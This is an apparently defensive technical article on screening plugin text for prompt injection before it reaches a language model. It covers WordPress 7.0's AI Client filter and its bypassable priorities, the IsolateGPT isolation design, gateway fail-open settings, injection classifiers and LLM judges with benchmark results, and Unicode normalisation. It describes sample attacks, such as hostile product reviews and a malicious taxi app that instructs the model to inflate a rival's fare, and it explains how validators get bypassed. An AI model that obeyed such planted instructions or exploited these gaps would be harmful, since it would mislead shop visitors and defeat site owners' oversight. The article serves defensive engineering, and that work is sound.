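WordPress 7.0 doesn't force plugins that have their own keys to use the AI Client. Axtolab says no enforcement inside WordPress can reach them, though a site owner can test plugins to find out which are affected. The shared client gives honest developers a reason to go through the host, much as MCP sampling did.

The filter doesn't cover all of WordPress' own client either. The client has two layers, a general PHP toolkit that communicates with providers and a WordPress wrapper around it. The filter is in the wrapper, so it misses prompts sent through the toolkit's own entry point. Axtolab's statement that the AI Client consults the filter before sending any prompt is therefore too broad, though it holds for the entry point that WordPress recommends.

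A bug in the test versions of WordPress 7.0 revealed the two entry points. WordPress documents one hook that runs before each generation and another that runs after it. The bug report *Hooks do not fire for wp_ai_client_prompt() flows*, by shadyvb, showed that neither hook ran when a plugin used the recommended function, although both ran when code called the toolkit directly. The wrapper had not passed on an object that the toolkit needed. WordPress fixed this before the release. A validator that relied on those hooks would have missed nearly every prompt from plugins that used the recommended function, and no error message would have appeared.

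### Who can get at the keys

Developers who build features on the AI Client don't need to handle keys, which prevents mistakes like that of the plugin that exposed its key in the visitor's browser. But the AI Client doesn't keep keys away from a hostile plugin. *Introducing the Connectors API in WordPress 7.0* (WordPress, 2026) explains that WordPress looks for a key in an environment variable, then in a PHP constant, and then in the database. WordPress masks database keys on the settings screen but doesn't encrypt them. Plugins run as PHP code in the same process as WordPress, with the same database access, so they can read a key from any of these places.

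A proposal on the WordPress bug tracker would encrypt the stored keys. It leaves the developers to decide whom they want to protect against, and lists plugins that read the site's options as one possibility. A developer replied that WordPress can't currently store a recoverable encrypted value without tying it to a secret, for example one in the site's configuration file. Plugins can read that file too, so encryption would help more against a stolen copy of the database than against a plugin.

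A shop owner could keep real control of the provider's key by storing it outside WordPress, in a gateway with its own process or server. WordPress would hold only a credential for the gateway, and a provider plugin would connect the two. A plugin that copied that credential could still reach the model only through the gateway, where the owner could repeat the check. The owner would also have to use the server's firewall to block direct connections to model providers. A plugin could still send text to its maker's server, and blocking those servers too would likely break plugins, because they also contact their makers for updates and licences.

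### When the validator is just another plugin

WordPress runs the callbacks on a filter in order of a priority number, and each one can change the decision it receives. Axtolab's callback runs at the usual priority of 10 and leaves an earlier refusal in place. A callback that runs later could turn Axtolab's refusal into an approval. Axtolab knows of no plugin that does this, but notes that WordPress filters have no way to make a decision final. A validator could choose a very high number to run last, but any other plugin can do the same. Plugins can also remove each other's callbacks.

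A validator in this position doesn't get a reliable source for the prompt either. WordPress doesn't pass the calling plugin's name to the filter, so Axtolab works it out from the call stack, PHP's record of which function called which. Its code goes back through the record to the first file in a plugin or theme folder. Several cases need special treatment:

- Axtolab's own callback is in the call stack of every prompt it inspects. The code has to skip Axtolab's own files, or it would attribute every prompt to itself. Axtolab calls this the first bug that other developers will run into.
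- Custom code outside the plugin and theme folders counts as part of WordPress itself, so only the budget for the whole site applies to it.
- Axtolab never blocks calls that it attributes to its own plugin.

This is probably good enough for dividing up a bill, but a security check depends on where the text came from. The call stack identifies only the code that made the call, which may have received the text from elsewhere. If the summariser passed its prompt to a shared helper plugin, Axtolab's method would identify the helper. Neither the summariser's name nor the helper's would show which of the forty reviews contained the instruction. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement of a reliable source would be easier to meet if WordPress gave each plugin its own credential for the client, or labelled text with its source when it arrived.

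WordPress allows prompts by default, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommend denying by default. If an administrator deactivates the validator, or it fails to load, WordPress finds no callback and sends the prompt. The same happens if a programmer forgets to return a value from the callback, because WordPress converts the missing value to "do not prevent". An uncaught error inside a callback, however, would stop the prompt and possibly the whole page, because WordPress runs the filter outside the code that catches errors. To fail closed without breaking the site, the validator has to catch its own errors and timeouts and return a refusal.

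### How WordPress put one setting out of reach

WordPress developers dealt with this weakness in one place. In the bug tracker ticket *A single config option to disable all LLM related features*, romainmrhenry asked for a single setting that would tell both WordPress and its plugins to leave AI off, while conceding that nobody could force plugins to respect it. The contributor justlevine wrote a patch that added a constant, now called `WP_AI_SUPPORT`, which the site owner sets in the configuration file, and a filter that lets other code switch AI on or off for a particular request.

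The dispute was about whether the constant or the filter should take precedence. A reviewer suggested that the constant should only supply the filter's starting value, as similar constants in WordPress do. justlevine objected that a shop or search plugin, or malicious code, could then turn AI back on after the owner had turned it off. With a deadline for translated text approaching, the developers nevertheless merged a version in which the filter could override the constant. Participants in the contributors' call agreed that this was a bug to be fixed before the final release.

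Another contributor, ozgursar, tested the fix on a development site. With the constant set to false, the settings page showed no AI providers. Before the fix, a line of code that forced the filter to true made them available again. After it, the same line had no effect. *Changeset 62241* (gziolo, 2026) added the fix to the 7.0 branch on 16 April 2026. WordPress now reads the constant first and, if it is false, returns before any plugin's callback can run.

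A central validator likewise needs to refuse prompts in code that runs outside the filter, so that no callback can reverse the refusal. WordPress does this only for the all-or-nothing switch. For individual prompts, a later callback can still overrule an earlier one, even though the developers decided this was unacceptable for the site owner's general preference.

The fix also achieves less than justlevine's argument about malicious code suggests, because a plugin that calls a provider with its own key never checks the constant. Another contributor on the same ticket acknowledged that there isn't really any way to prevent AI tools completely.

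### Changes after 7.0

WordPress has not strengthened the filter since then. The developer guide to version 7.1 lists no change to it, and the only entry under the AI heading is a fix to how the client handles function calls from a model (WordPress, 2026). Version 7.1 also added an automated test that sagardeshmukh, in *AI Client*, had reported missing. It covers one generation method when AI is switched off.

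As of 1 November 2026, the development code for version 7.2 moves the filter into its own method. According to WordPress' *class-wp-ai-client-prompt-builder.php*, the filter still starts from "do not prevent", accepts only a yes or a no, and passes callbacks a copy of the builder. The development version of WordPress' *ai-client.php* adds a second entry function, for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and are useful for search. A plugin could use this function to send customer reviews to a provider. The embedding function has a separate builder, and the prompt filter now belongs specifically to the prompt builder, so a validator's developer should check whether embedding requests need their own callback.

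In the feature request *Add action to `WP_AI_Client_Prompt_Builder` for builder-level configuration injection*, takshil proposed a hook that would run other plugins' code as soon as WordPress creates a builder, so that a site owner could set preferred models for every plugin at once. The hook would give plugins some influence over the content of a request, but it would run too early for a validator, because the calling plugin could still add text afterwards and its own settings would take precedence. The request was awaiting review in May 2026.

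### A stronger design in IsolateGPT

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose architecture separates applications from each other. It has a trusted hub and "spokes", each of which runs one application in its own process, with its own language model instance and memory.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare fares from two taxi services and book the cheaper one. The hub identifies the applications the request needs and starts a spoke for each. Each taxi application's text enters only the model in its own spoke. The applications are not directly connected. If one needs something from another, it sends a message in a fixed format to the hub, which asks the user for permission before passing it on.

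In an ordinary assistant, both taxi applications would put their descriptions into the same context, as AMZPRO did in ChatGPT. Wu and colleagues built such an assistant for comparison and gave it a malicious taxi application whose text included an instruction to inflate the rival's fare. The attack worked in that assistant but failed in IsolateGPT, because the instruction never reached the model that handled the rival's fare. The researchers also tested cases in which one application steals another's data, an assistant exposes data by accident, and vague wording causes a change the user didn't want. They report that IsolateGPT protects against many such problems without losing any functionality.

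For three-quarters of the test queries, IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than the assistant without isolation. The other queries were slowed more, presumably because they needed more exchanges between applications, each of which adds work for the hub and the models. A 30% slowdown is probably tolerable in a chat window. But these results come from a research prototype, and a production system with other models could have quite different timings.

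IsolateGPT meets the requirements that WordPress fails, at least for traffic between applications. The hub runs outside the applications' processes, identifies which spoke sent each message, and handles everything that passes between spokes. It differs from a central validator because it mainly controls which applications may communicate with each other. If the review summariser ran in a spoke, a hostile review could still take over that spoke's model and distort the summary, but it would be much harder for it to reach the customer's order history in another spoke. To check the reviews themselves, a developer would have to add a validator between each application and its own model, still outside the application's process.

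The design also depends on the user's answers. A person who asked for a taxi can judge whether one taxi company needs a message from the other, but a visitor to the kettle shop wouldn't know whether to let the review plugin query the stock plugin. The shop would have to set those permissions in advance.

### Settings that decide what happens on failure

Even a validator that plugins can't touch may let prompts through because of how its operator configured it. ContextForge, IBM's open-source gateway for MCP traffic, runs checks before and after tool calls, so it can test tool results as well as arguments. (IBM calls these checks plugins too, but they belong to the gateway's operator.) For each check, the operator chooses one of four modes, which IBM's *Plugin Framework Specification* defines as follows:

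| Mode | If the check finds a violation | If the check itself fails |
|---|---|---|
| `enforce` (the default) | Blocks the request | Blocks the request |
| `enforce_ignore_error` | Blocks the request | Logs the error and continues |
| `permissive` | Logs the violation and continues | Logs the error and continues |
| `disabled` | Does not run | Does not run |

A check that fails open can catch a hostile review in every test and still let it through when the detection service is down. An operator may choose this mode deliberately, because a shop loses customers if its help chat goes down whenever a detector fails. The choice should depend on what the model can do. Failing open is easier to defend for a model that only writes summaries than for one that can issue refunds.

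The global setting `fail_on_plugin_error`, which is off by default, also affects what happens when a check hits an error. IBM's *Plugin Framework* guide explains that with the setting off, each check's mode decides, so a check in `enforce` mode still blocks the request. With the setting on, an error stops the request in any mode, including `permissive`. A comment in IBM's sample configuration describes the off value as continuing when a check fails, which an operator could easily misread as meaning that every check fails open.

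The same guide defines a check's time limit in seconds and uses 30 in its basic examples. A later example, for busy systems, sets the limit to 5000 and describes this as five seconds, but by IBM's definition it would be 83 minutes. If an operator copied the example, a check could run for over an hour without passing or refusing a prompt.

ContextForge can run a check inside the gateway or as a separate server. In IBM's own benchmarks, an internal check adds less than a millisecond and an external one adds 10 to 100 milliseconds. An internal check has full access to the gateway's internals, so a bug in it can affect the rest of the gateway. An external check is closer to Anderson's idea of a protected mechanism, and even a 100-millisecond delay is short compared with the time a model usually needs to write a reply.

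The ContextForge organisation's newer framework, CPEX, separates a check's powers from its response to errors. ContextForge's *Execution Modes* gives three options for errors. With `fail`, the default, the request stops. With `ignore`, CPEX logs the error and carries on. With `disable`, it does the same but also turns the check off for the remaining requests. `disable` is convenient for an unreliable logging service but a poor choice for a validator, because a single malformed review that crashes the check would leave every later prompt unchecked.

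Upgrades can also reduce coverage. An operator can limit a ContextForge check to certain tenants, servers or tools. Before version 1.0.0-RC3, the check ran if any of the listed conditions matched. Now all the conditions within a group must match. If the shop had set up a check for "this tenant or this tool", the same configuration would now run it only for requests that involve both.

Version 2.2.0 of Tyk's gateway, AI Studio, changed which data its tool filters check. According to Tyk, any filter on a tool previously ran on the tool's response. Now a filter runs on the tool's input unless the operator has marked it as a response filter. After the upgrade, an unmarked filter that used to read the forty reviews would read only the product number. AI Studio logs a warning the first time such a filter runs.

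Tyk's tool filters fail closed in both directions, and the caller gets a generic refusal that doesn't name the filter or the reason, so that nobody can use refusals to work out the configuration. Its filters on a model's replies fail open instead, so if one takes too long to find a home address, the user receives the reply with the address in it.

In the free Community Edition of AI Studio, an operator can create and attach filters, but the software doesn't run them. Content passes through unchanged, and AI Studio logs a warning. An operator who relied on the list of attached filters would wrongly believe that content was being checked. Pressing the test button in the filter editor would reveal the problem, because it returns an error message that this is an Enterprise feature.

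## Deciding what to test and what to do with the result

Once every prompt has to wait for a decision, the host's developer must choose which tests determine it. Some tests have exact answers and take almost no time. Others estimate whether a text would mislead a model, which is slower and can be wrong. It makes sense to run the exact tests first so that the slower ones have fewer prompts to check.

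The host should first convert different encodings of the same text into one standard form (canonicalisation), so that all the tests work on the same characters. A validator can then test the prompt's size, role and format, compare it with a registered template, verify the source of each piece, search for patterns and personal data, run a trained classifier, and query a second language model. These tests are listed roughly from least to most computation.

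### Tests with exact answers

A size limit saves money and helps keep later tests from missing part of the text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen injection detectors that read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time. Most ignore anything beyond their limit, so the host has to split long text or refuse it. Microsoft's hosted injection detector, Prompt Shields, accepts at most 10,000 characters per prompt and five documents, according to *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* If the kettle shop submitted each of its forty reviews as a document, it would need at least eight requests.

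Tests of role and format catch a review placed in the system role, a field the plugin never declared, or a product number with letters in it. A failed test proves that the prompt breaks a rule, but a well-formed review can pass and still be harmful.

A format test can be more useful if plugins register their prompts with the host in advance. The review summariser's developer would submit a template with three typed slots and an instruction to condense the reviews. The slots would hold a product number, a length from one to five sentences, and a list of reviews of up to 2,000 characters each. After approval, the host stores the template. The plugin then sends only the slot values, and the host builds the prompt. The plugin can't change the instruction, and a slot for a number can't hold a sentence, so only the reviews can add unknown text to the prompt.

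*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) includes a template of this shape for a family of Polish language models. It has slots for a numbered list of documents and the user's question. The fixed text contains instructions to answer only from the documents, cite them by number, and reply with a set sentence if they don't contain the answer. The PLLuM developers use the template to get well-sourced answers rather than for security, but a host could approve the instructions once and then test only the documents and the question.

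Registration also helps against the malicious summariser that tells the model to dwell on a kettle's faults, because a person who reads the template before installation can question that instruction. The host has to repeat this review whenever the template changes. Registration doesn't suit plugins that write new instructions for each task, and a free-text slot can still contain an injection.

### Labels and integrity hashes

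A provenance label is only useful if nobody can change the label or the text after the host attaches it. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, propose integrity hashes for this. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes when the data does. In their framework:

1. The host computes a hash from a prompt's origin, content and metadata.
2. It wraps the text in tags that mark it as coming from a user or a tool, and includes the hash in the tag.
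3. Before the model processes the text, the host verifies the hash. If it is valid, the host can record the metadata for a later audit. If not, the host can reject the prompt and log the whole request.

Neelou and colleagues compare this to HMAC, a method of signing requests with a secret key. If the hash didn't require a key, a plugin that altered a review could compute a new one. With a key that only the host holds, the check would reveal an edit made after approval, which is a risk with the shared prompt object in WordPress.

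A valid hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since the host received it. A malicious review from the shop's own database still has a correct label and a valid hash. To handle such text, A2AS adds instructions telling the model to distrust anything inside the tags. Neelou and colleagues claim that this significantly reduces successful attacks, but they report no measurements. They also acknowledge that models may interpret the instructions differently and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them. The hashes use well-established cryptography, so a host can adopt them without relying on the rest of A2AS.

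### Patterns, and which messages they cover

A pattern test looks for text of a particular shape, such as a phone number or a forbidden word. Cloud APIM's *Prompt validator* describes one for Otoroshi, an open-source gateway. The operator writes lists of allow and deny patterns. A message passes only if it matches no deny pattern and, when there are allow patterns, at least one of them. Otoroshi applies this rule to every message in the request.

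In one of Cloud APIM's examples, the allow pattern matches "product", "pricing" or "support", and the deny pattern matches "competitor", "internal" or "confidential". In the kettle shop, this rule would reject the question "Does it whistle?" because it contains none of the allowed words. It would also reject a review that called the kettle a better product than any competitor's. But a hostile review would pass if it included the word "product" and avoided the three denied words. Allow patterns are far more useful when they describe the complete text, such as a product number of exactly eight digits.

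An operator can stack several of these validators. According to Cloud APIM's documentation, all of them must pass, and their patterns accumulate. These two descriptions are equivalent for deny patterns but not for allow patterns, because if Otoroshi pools the allow lists, a match with any one of them is enough. An operator who adds a second allow list to tighten the rule should test whether it has loosened it instead.

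Apache APISIX, another open-source gateway, uses the same two kinds of list but checks much less of the request by default. It examines only the last message, and only text in the user role. Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-guard* gives the example of a rule against phone numbers, under which APISIX refuses a request with a phone number in the last user message but accepts it if the number is in the system message or an earlier user message. This is a serious gap for plugin text, because carelessly written plugins put reviews in the system role, carefully written ones put them in the tool role, and the default setting checks neither.

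One setting extends the test to all roles, and another extends it to the whole conversation. The second joins the messages before testing them, which makes deny patterns stricter but allow patterns looser, because one match anywhere is now enough. In the documentation's final example, APISIX accepts four messages although only one contains the required price. The allow pattern, labelled "US dollar amount", requires only one digit, so it would also match "2 kettles".

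Apache APISIX also lets traffic through unchecked by default if it doesn't recognise the format. To make the check fail closed, an operator has to change that setting to "error".

Pattern matching is a poor test for prompt injection. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used a set of keyword rules as a baseline in its comparison of detectors. The rules caught 3.5% of the injections in the main test but blocked 22.9% of 1,472 harmless prompts on security and related subjects. A host should use patterns only for text with a fixed form.

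Some personal data, including email addresses and national identity numbers, has a recognizable form. Names and postal addresses are harder to detect and usually need a language-specific model. The detector that Kocoń and colleagues use replaces what it finds with placeholders such as PERSON, so a review remains readable without its author's name. They write that this step guarantees compliance with EU data protection and AI law. That claim is too strong, because there is no way to tell from the detector's output whether it missed any personal data.

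### Trained classifiers

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples to score texts. The validator blocks texts that score above a threshold. Neelou and colleagues object that classifiers can be prohibitively slow, but Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured about 15 milliseconds per text for several small ones. At that speed, a host can test every review separately.

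Accuracy is the larger problem. Words like "ignore" are common in injections, and a classifier can learn to react to the word instead of the meaning. To measure this, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They looked for words that rank much higher in a collection of attacks than in ordinary requests, and removed irrelevant ones with help from a language model and three human reviewers. They then had the language model write harmless sentences containing the remaining words. After further checks, they had 339 sentences with one, two or three trigger words each.

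Meta's first Prompt Guard let fewer than 1% of these sentences through, and ProtectAI's second version let 57% through. Either would probably block a review that advises other buyers to ignore the instructions in the manual.

Li and Liu then trained a classifier of their own. They fed it every token in its vocabulary one at a time, noted which ones it misclassified as attacks, generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, and retrained it from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64% to 87%, and it detected 77% of the attacks in two other test sets. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented the work at a conference in July under the title *PIGuard* and renamed the classifier to match.

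Newer models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model Granite blocked 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard blocked 0% and 3.5%, respectively. These results cover only harmless text, so they don't show how many injections the models would catch.

NotInject may also be easier than real traffic. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts on security and related subjects from public datasets, and their best classifier, which scored almost perfectly on the main test, blocked 31% of them. Retraining it with 419 harmless examples full of suspicious language cut false blocks on similar, specially written prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but the classifier still blocked 31% of the public prompts. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem either, because many of the harmless prompts scored above 0.9. The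 public prompts were chosen to be difficult, so an ordinary shop would see a lower rate.

Liu's comparison is closer to a plugin host's situation because it uses the results of tool calls. AgentDojo and τ-bench are sets of simulated tasks for agents, and each comes with the tool calls that solve its tasks. Liu replayed those calls without a language model, which produced results that were certain to be harmless. He then inserted published attacks into the data, replayed the calls, and labelled as injected every result that had changed. He also used BIPIA, an older test with emails, tables and code.

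This table shows false blocks at each detector's default threshold. For the detection figures, Liu instead set each detector's threshold so that it blocked 1% of the harmless texts in the same test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results blocked | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
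| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message that only confirmed a password change. The share of tasks that failed was higher than the share of tool results that were wrongly blocked, because a task usually needs several tool calls and one false block is enough to stop it.

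PIGuard did extremely well on BIPIA because its training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, although not the particular attacks in Liu's main test. It also includes most of the attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of those attacks and 56% of the ones that weren't in its training data, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks. Liu's search for exact copies found no text shared between its training data and any of the tests, but its developers did train it on instructions planted in documents and tool results.

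Liu set the thresholds on the same harmless data he used for the results, and the attacks weren't tailored to the detectors, so the detection rates are upper limits. Still, the table is a good reason to choose a classifier whose training data resembles the host's plugin text. It also suggests that a high score on a single public test is weak evidence.

Provenance labels can also help a classifier. Sheltron, one detector in the study, accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu labelled the harmless τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other", the share that Sheltron wrongly blocked fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Detection at the 1% setting rose slightly on τ-bench but fell from 30% to 20% on AgentDojo, so the label mostly prevents false alarms.

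Liu's study leaves out closed commercial services such as Prompt Shields. In *Prompt Shields* (October 2024), Microsoft listed eight languages in which it had trained and tested the service, and warned that quality might vary in others. A shop with reviews in Polish or Urdu would have to test the service on them.

### A second language model as judge

A larger language model can judge whether a text is an injection. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) prompts a model for a score from 0 to 1 and, by default, rejects any text that scores above 0.8. The main advantage of this method is that the host can also give the model the user's request. An instruction to forward an email might be an attack in one task and exactly what the user wanted in another, and a classifier that reads only the email can't distinguish the two.

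The wording of the judge's instructions has a large effect on what it blocks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four versions on about 10,000 prompts. One version caught 11% of indirect injections and blocked 1.4% of harmless prompts. Another, which gave the model the role of a security analyst, caught 93% of the injections but blocked 18.9% of harmless prompts, and it also blocked 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

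Liu used two mid-sized models as judges. He gave them the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The judges caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the agent tasks at the 1% setting, fewer than the best classifiers did. One judge caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that change how the model answers the user's question. The review with instructions to recommend another brand is this kind of attack. Liu's instructions focused on actions and he didn't try other wordings, so a judge with broader instructions might do better.

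Judges are also slow. In Li and Liu's 2024 test, GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds per text, about 500 times as long as a small classifier. Current models may be faster, but few hosts would want to run a judge on every piece of plugin text.

### What happens when attacks are rare

Suppose a host handles 1,000,000 plugin-generated prompts a day, and 1,000 of them are hostile. Its validator has a miss rate of 5%, so it stops 950 of the hostile prompts. The number of harmless prompts it stops depends on the false block rate:

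| | 1% false block rate | 0.1% false block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless prompts stopped | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 8.7% | 48.7% |

Even if a validator caught every attack, only 9.1% of its blocks would be correct at a 1% false block rate. For 90% of the blocks to be correct, the false block rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one harmless prompt in 10,000. Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for their own classifiers with the same proportion of attacks, and found that 7.0% and 3.8% of the blocks would be correct.

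A judge can help here if it reads only the prompts the classifier has flagged. In the 1% case, that means 10,940 prompts a day instead of a million. If the judge confirmed 90% of the real attacks and cleared 90% of the false alarms, the host would block 855 hostile prompts and 999 harmless ones, so 46% of the blocks would be correct, but 95 more attacks would get through. These figures assume that the judge is no more likely to make a mistake on the texts that misled the classifier, which is probably optimistic.

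The chance of a false block also grows with the number of pieces tested in a single prompt. If the shop tests forty harmless reviews separately at a 1% false block rate, and the errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one review fails. Refusing the whole summary whenever a review fails would make the plugin almost useless, whereas leaving out that one review would hardly affect the summary.

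### Choosing a response

A validator that can only pass or refuse text turns every false alarm into a failed request. A host with more options can match the response to the problem:

| Decision | When it fits | What to tell the plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The exact tests succeed and no score is above its threshold | Nothing extra |
| Rewrite | The task can do without the problem text, such as a home address or one review out of forty | Which slot the host changed, and how |
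| Pass as marked data | The model needs the text but has no reason to follow instructions in it | That the text went in as data |
| Ask the user | The user understands the request and what could go wrong | The user's answer |
| Refuse | The prompt breaks an exact rule, or it has a high score and the model has tools that could do harm | Whether to try again and, for an exact rule, the reason |

When the host rewrites a prompt, deleting hostile text is safer than having a model rephrase it, because the rephrasing model has to process that text too. The host needs to report the deletion to the plugin so that the plugin doesn't list forty reviews as summarised when the model received thirty-nine.

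Passing text as marked data is a sensible default for anything a plugin retrieves, even if no test flags it. The host can mark the text with A2AS tags or with spotlighting, an option in Microsoft's Prompt Shields that encodes documents in base-64 so they don't look like ordinary sentences. Spotlighting is off by default. It uses more tokens and can push a large document over the size limit, and the model occasionally mentions the encoding in its answer for no reason. The host should run its other tests before encoding, while the text is still readable. Marking doesn't force a model to ignore instructions in the text, so it isn't enough on its own when the model can issue refunds.

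The kettle shop would do better to leave a suspicious review out and queue it for the owner than to ask its visitors, who can't evaluate it.

Refusal messages have to help honest developers without helping attackers. APISIX returns one message when a request matches no allow pattern and another when it contains prohibited content, so an attacker can work out which list blocked the request. Tyk's generic refusal avoids that, but a developer who put a review in the wrong message role can't tell from it what went wrong.

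A reasonable compromise is to give a full explanation when a prompt fails an exact rule, since the host publishes those rules anyway, and only a reference number when a classifier or judge rejects it. The site owner can use the number to find the details in the host's log. The message should also indicate whether the refusal is permanent. WordPress returns a "service unavailable" status, which doesn't make this clear, so a plugin might keep sending a prompt that will never pass.

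### A working cascade in PLLuM

The PLLuM project puts several of these tests in order in a program called Guard, which sits between users and the Polish models. Guard checks requests and replies separately, and it detects the language of a text so that it can send it to the right tests. According to Kocoń and colleagues, the steps are:

1. A detector replaces personal data with placeholders, so that the later steps don't receive it.
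2. Word lists and patterns block slurs, known attack phrases and other banned expressions, and three classifiers look for harmful, erotic and aggressive text.
3. If a classifier objects, Guard can ask the language model to revise its answer or refuse.

Guard mainly looks for offensive and dangerous content, so its results are weak evidence of how well it detects indirect injection. Its overall accuracy was 94% on a test of 1,600 items, 1,000 of them disallowed, which is a far higher share than in real traffic. If Guard blocked 6% of harmless prompts on the host with a million prompts a day, it would stop about 60,000 of them. The classifier results that Kocoń and colleagues published for aggression can't all be correct. They give a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 score of 0.76, but F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and can't be higher than both.

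Guard treats a reply differently depending on whether the user receives it all at once or as the model writes it. If the user receives it all at once, Guard waits for the complete text and runs all the tests. If one fails, Guard can send a repair prompt asking the model for a corrected version, then test the new text before anyone reads it. It can instead return a fixed message.

When a reply streams to the user, Guard collects each full sentence, tests it and sends it on if it passes. If a sentence fails, Guard stops the stream and shows a refusal message. It can't repair the answer because the user has already read the beginning. Testing one sentence at a time is also more likely to miss a problem that only becomes clear over several sentences.

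A validator for plugin text can nearly always work on complete texts, because the model doesn't start until the host has assembled the input. The host can remove a review and test what remains before sending the prompt.

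## Why rewritten and encoded input is hard to filter

Even when the host has the complete text, the validator may not interpret it as the model does, because the two have different training and different limits. If the validator misses an instruction that the model recognizes, the prompt passes and the model may follow the instruction.

A detector can miss an attack even when the attacker isn't clever. If it stops at its length limit, it can miss a sentence at the end of a long review that the model processes in full. A detector trained mainly on English may score a Polish review almost at random, although a large model handles Polish well. This mismatch between detector and model can also cause false alarms, for instance if the validator mistakes a kettle's serial number for encoded text.

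Part of the mismatch arises because a useful model can understand customers who misspell words, mix languages and use slang. The same ability lets it interpret text that a small detector can't.

### Ways to write the same thing

Most of the variations that cause trouble also occur in harmless text, so a host can't simply ban them.

| Class | Everyday example | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
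| Character encoding | A web page stores "é" as `&eacute;` | Decode it by the encoding's published rules |
| Look-alike and invisible characters | A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" | Compare look-alikes using Unicode's tables, and remove or flag invisible characters |
| Another language | A customer writes a review in Polish | Use a detector trained in that language, or test a translated copy as well |
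| Paraphrase | "It costs £30" becomes "it costs as much as three cinema tickets" | Use a classifier or a language model that can judge meaning |
| Division over several messages | A customer posts a long review in two parts | Join the parts before testing |
| Text in images | A customer uploads a photo of the instructions on the box | Extract and test the text, or refuse images that the task doesn't need |

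### Preparing a prompt for the tests

Canonicalisation deals with the mechanical differences. A host could prepare each prompt like this:

1. **Set limits.** The host runs its size and format tests. It applies the length limit again after decoding, because some formats expand.
2. **Normalise Unicode.** Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often allows several ways to store the same character. For example, "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The sample code in UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* treats the two as different until it converts them to NFC, one of Unicode's standard forms.
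3. **Handle invisible and look-alike characters.** The host removes or flags invisible characters that the field doesn't need, and makes a separate copy of the text for comparing look-alikes.
4. **Decode to a fixed depth.** The host undoes the encodings it expects, up to perhaps two layers, and repeats steps 2 and 3 after each layer. If encoded text remains, it refuses the text or sends it for a closer check. Without a fixed depth, somebody could keep the validator busy with text encoded many times over.
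5. **Rejoin the conversation.** The host tests each new piece on its own and again together with the pieces already in the model's context. It keeps the provenance label on each part.
6. **Run the tests.**
7. **Forward exactly the text that passed.**

For step 3, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) specifies ways to detect misleading characters. Its table of look-alikes gives a common substitute for each group of similar characters. Software uses the table to convert strings into "skeletons", and a person could confuse two strings whose skeletons match. A validator can compare the skeleton of the incoming text with the skeletons of its search patterns. The table has about 6,565 entries, but it lists individual characters, and paultendo, in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, identifies the table's coverage as the method's weak point.

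A skeleton is useful only for comparison, and the documentation of a Perl implementation on MetaCPAN warns against displaying, storing or transmitting one. The table replaces "m" with "rn" and the digit 1 with a lower-case "l", so "1 minute" becomes "l rninute".

The host therefore needs one copy of the text for the model and one or more working copies for the tests, such as a skeleton or a translation. It should also test the model's copy, because if it tests only a cleaned copy and then forwards the original, the model receives characters that no test covered. The host should not change the model's copy after testing it, and a keyed hash can reveal any later change. Spotlighting is an acceptable exception because anyone can reverse its encoding to recover the tested text.

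### What normalisation can damage

Suppose a customer writes "Café kettle, holds 1½ litres" and the plugin that collects the reviews encodes the "é" twice, which is a common bug. This is what happens to the text:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The review arrives | `Caf&amp;eacute; kettle, holds 1½ litres` |
| First decoding | `Caf&eacute; kettle, holds 1½ litres` |
| Second decoding | `Café kettle, holds 1½ litres` |
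| Conversion to NFC | `Café kettle, holds 1½ litres` |
| Conversion to NFKC instead | `Café kettle, holds 11⁄2 litres` |

After the second decoding, a search for "Café" finds the review. Unlike NFC, NFKC also replaces special characters with simpler equivalents. It turns "½" into a 1, a slash and a 2, so "1½ litres" becomes "11/2 litres", and the model might then tell visitors that the kettle holds five and a half litres. NFC is safer for the model's copy, and the host can use NFKC on a working copy.

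Applying both NFKC and the look-alike table to the same working copy takes some care because they convert some characters differently. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo lists the conflicts. For example, NFKC turns the old long s, "ſ", into an "s", while the look-alike table turns it into an "f". A host that applies NFKC first would never compare the "ſ" with an "f".

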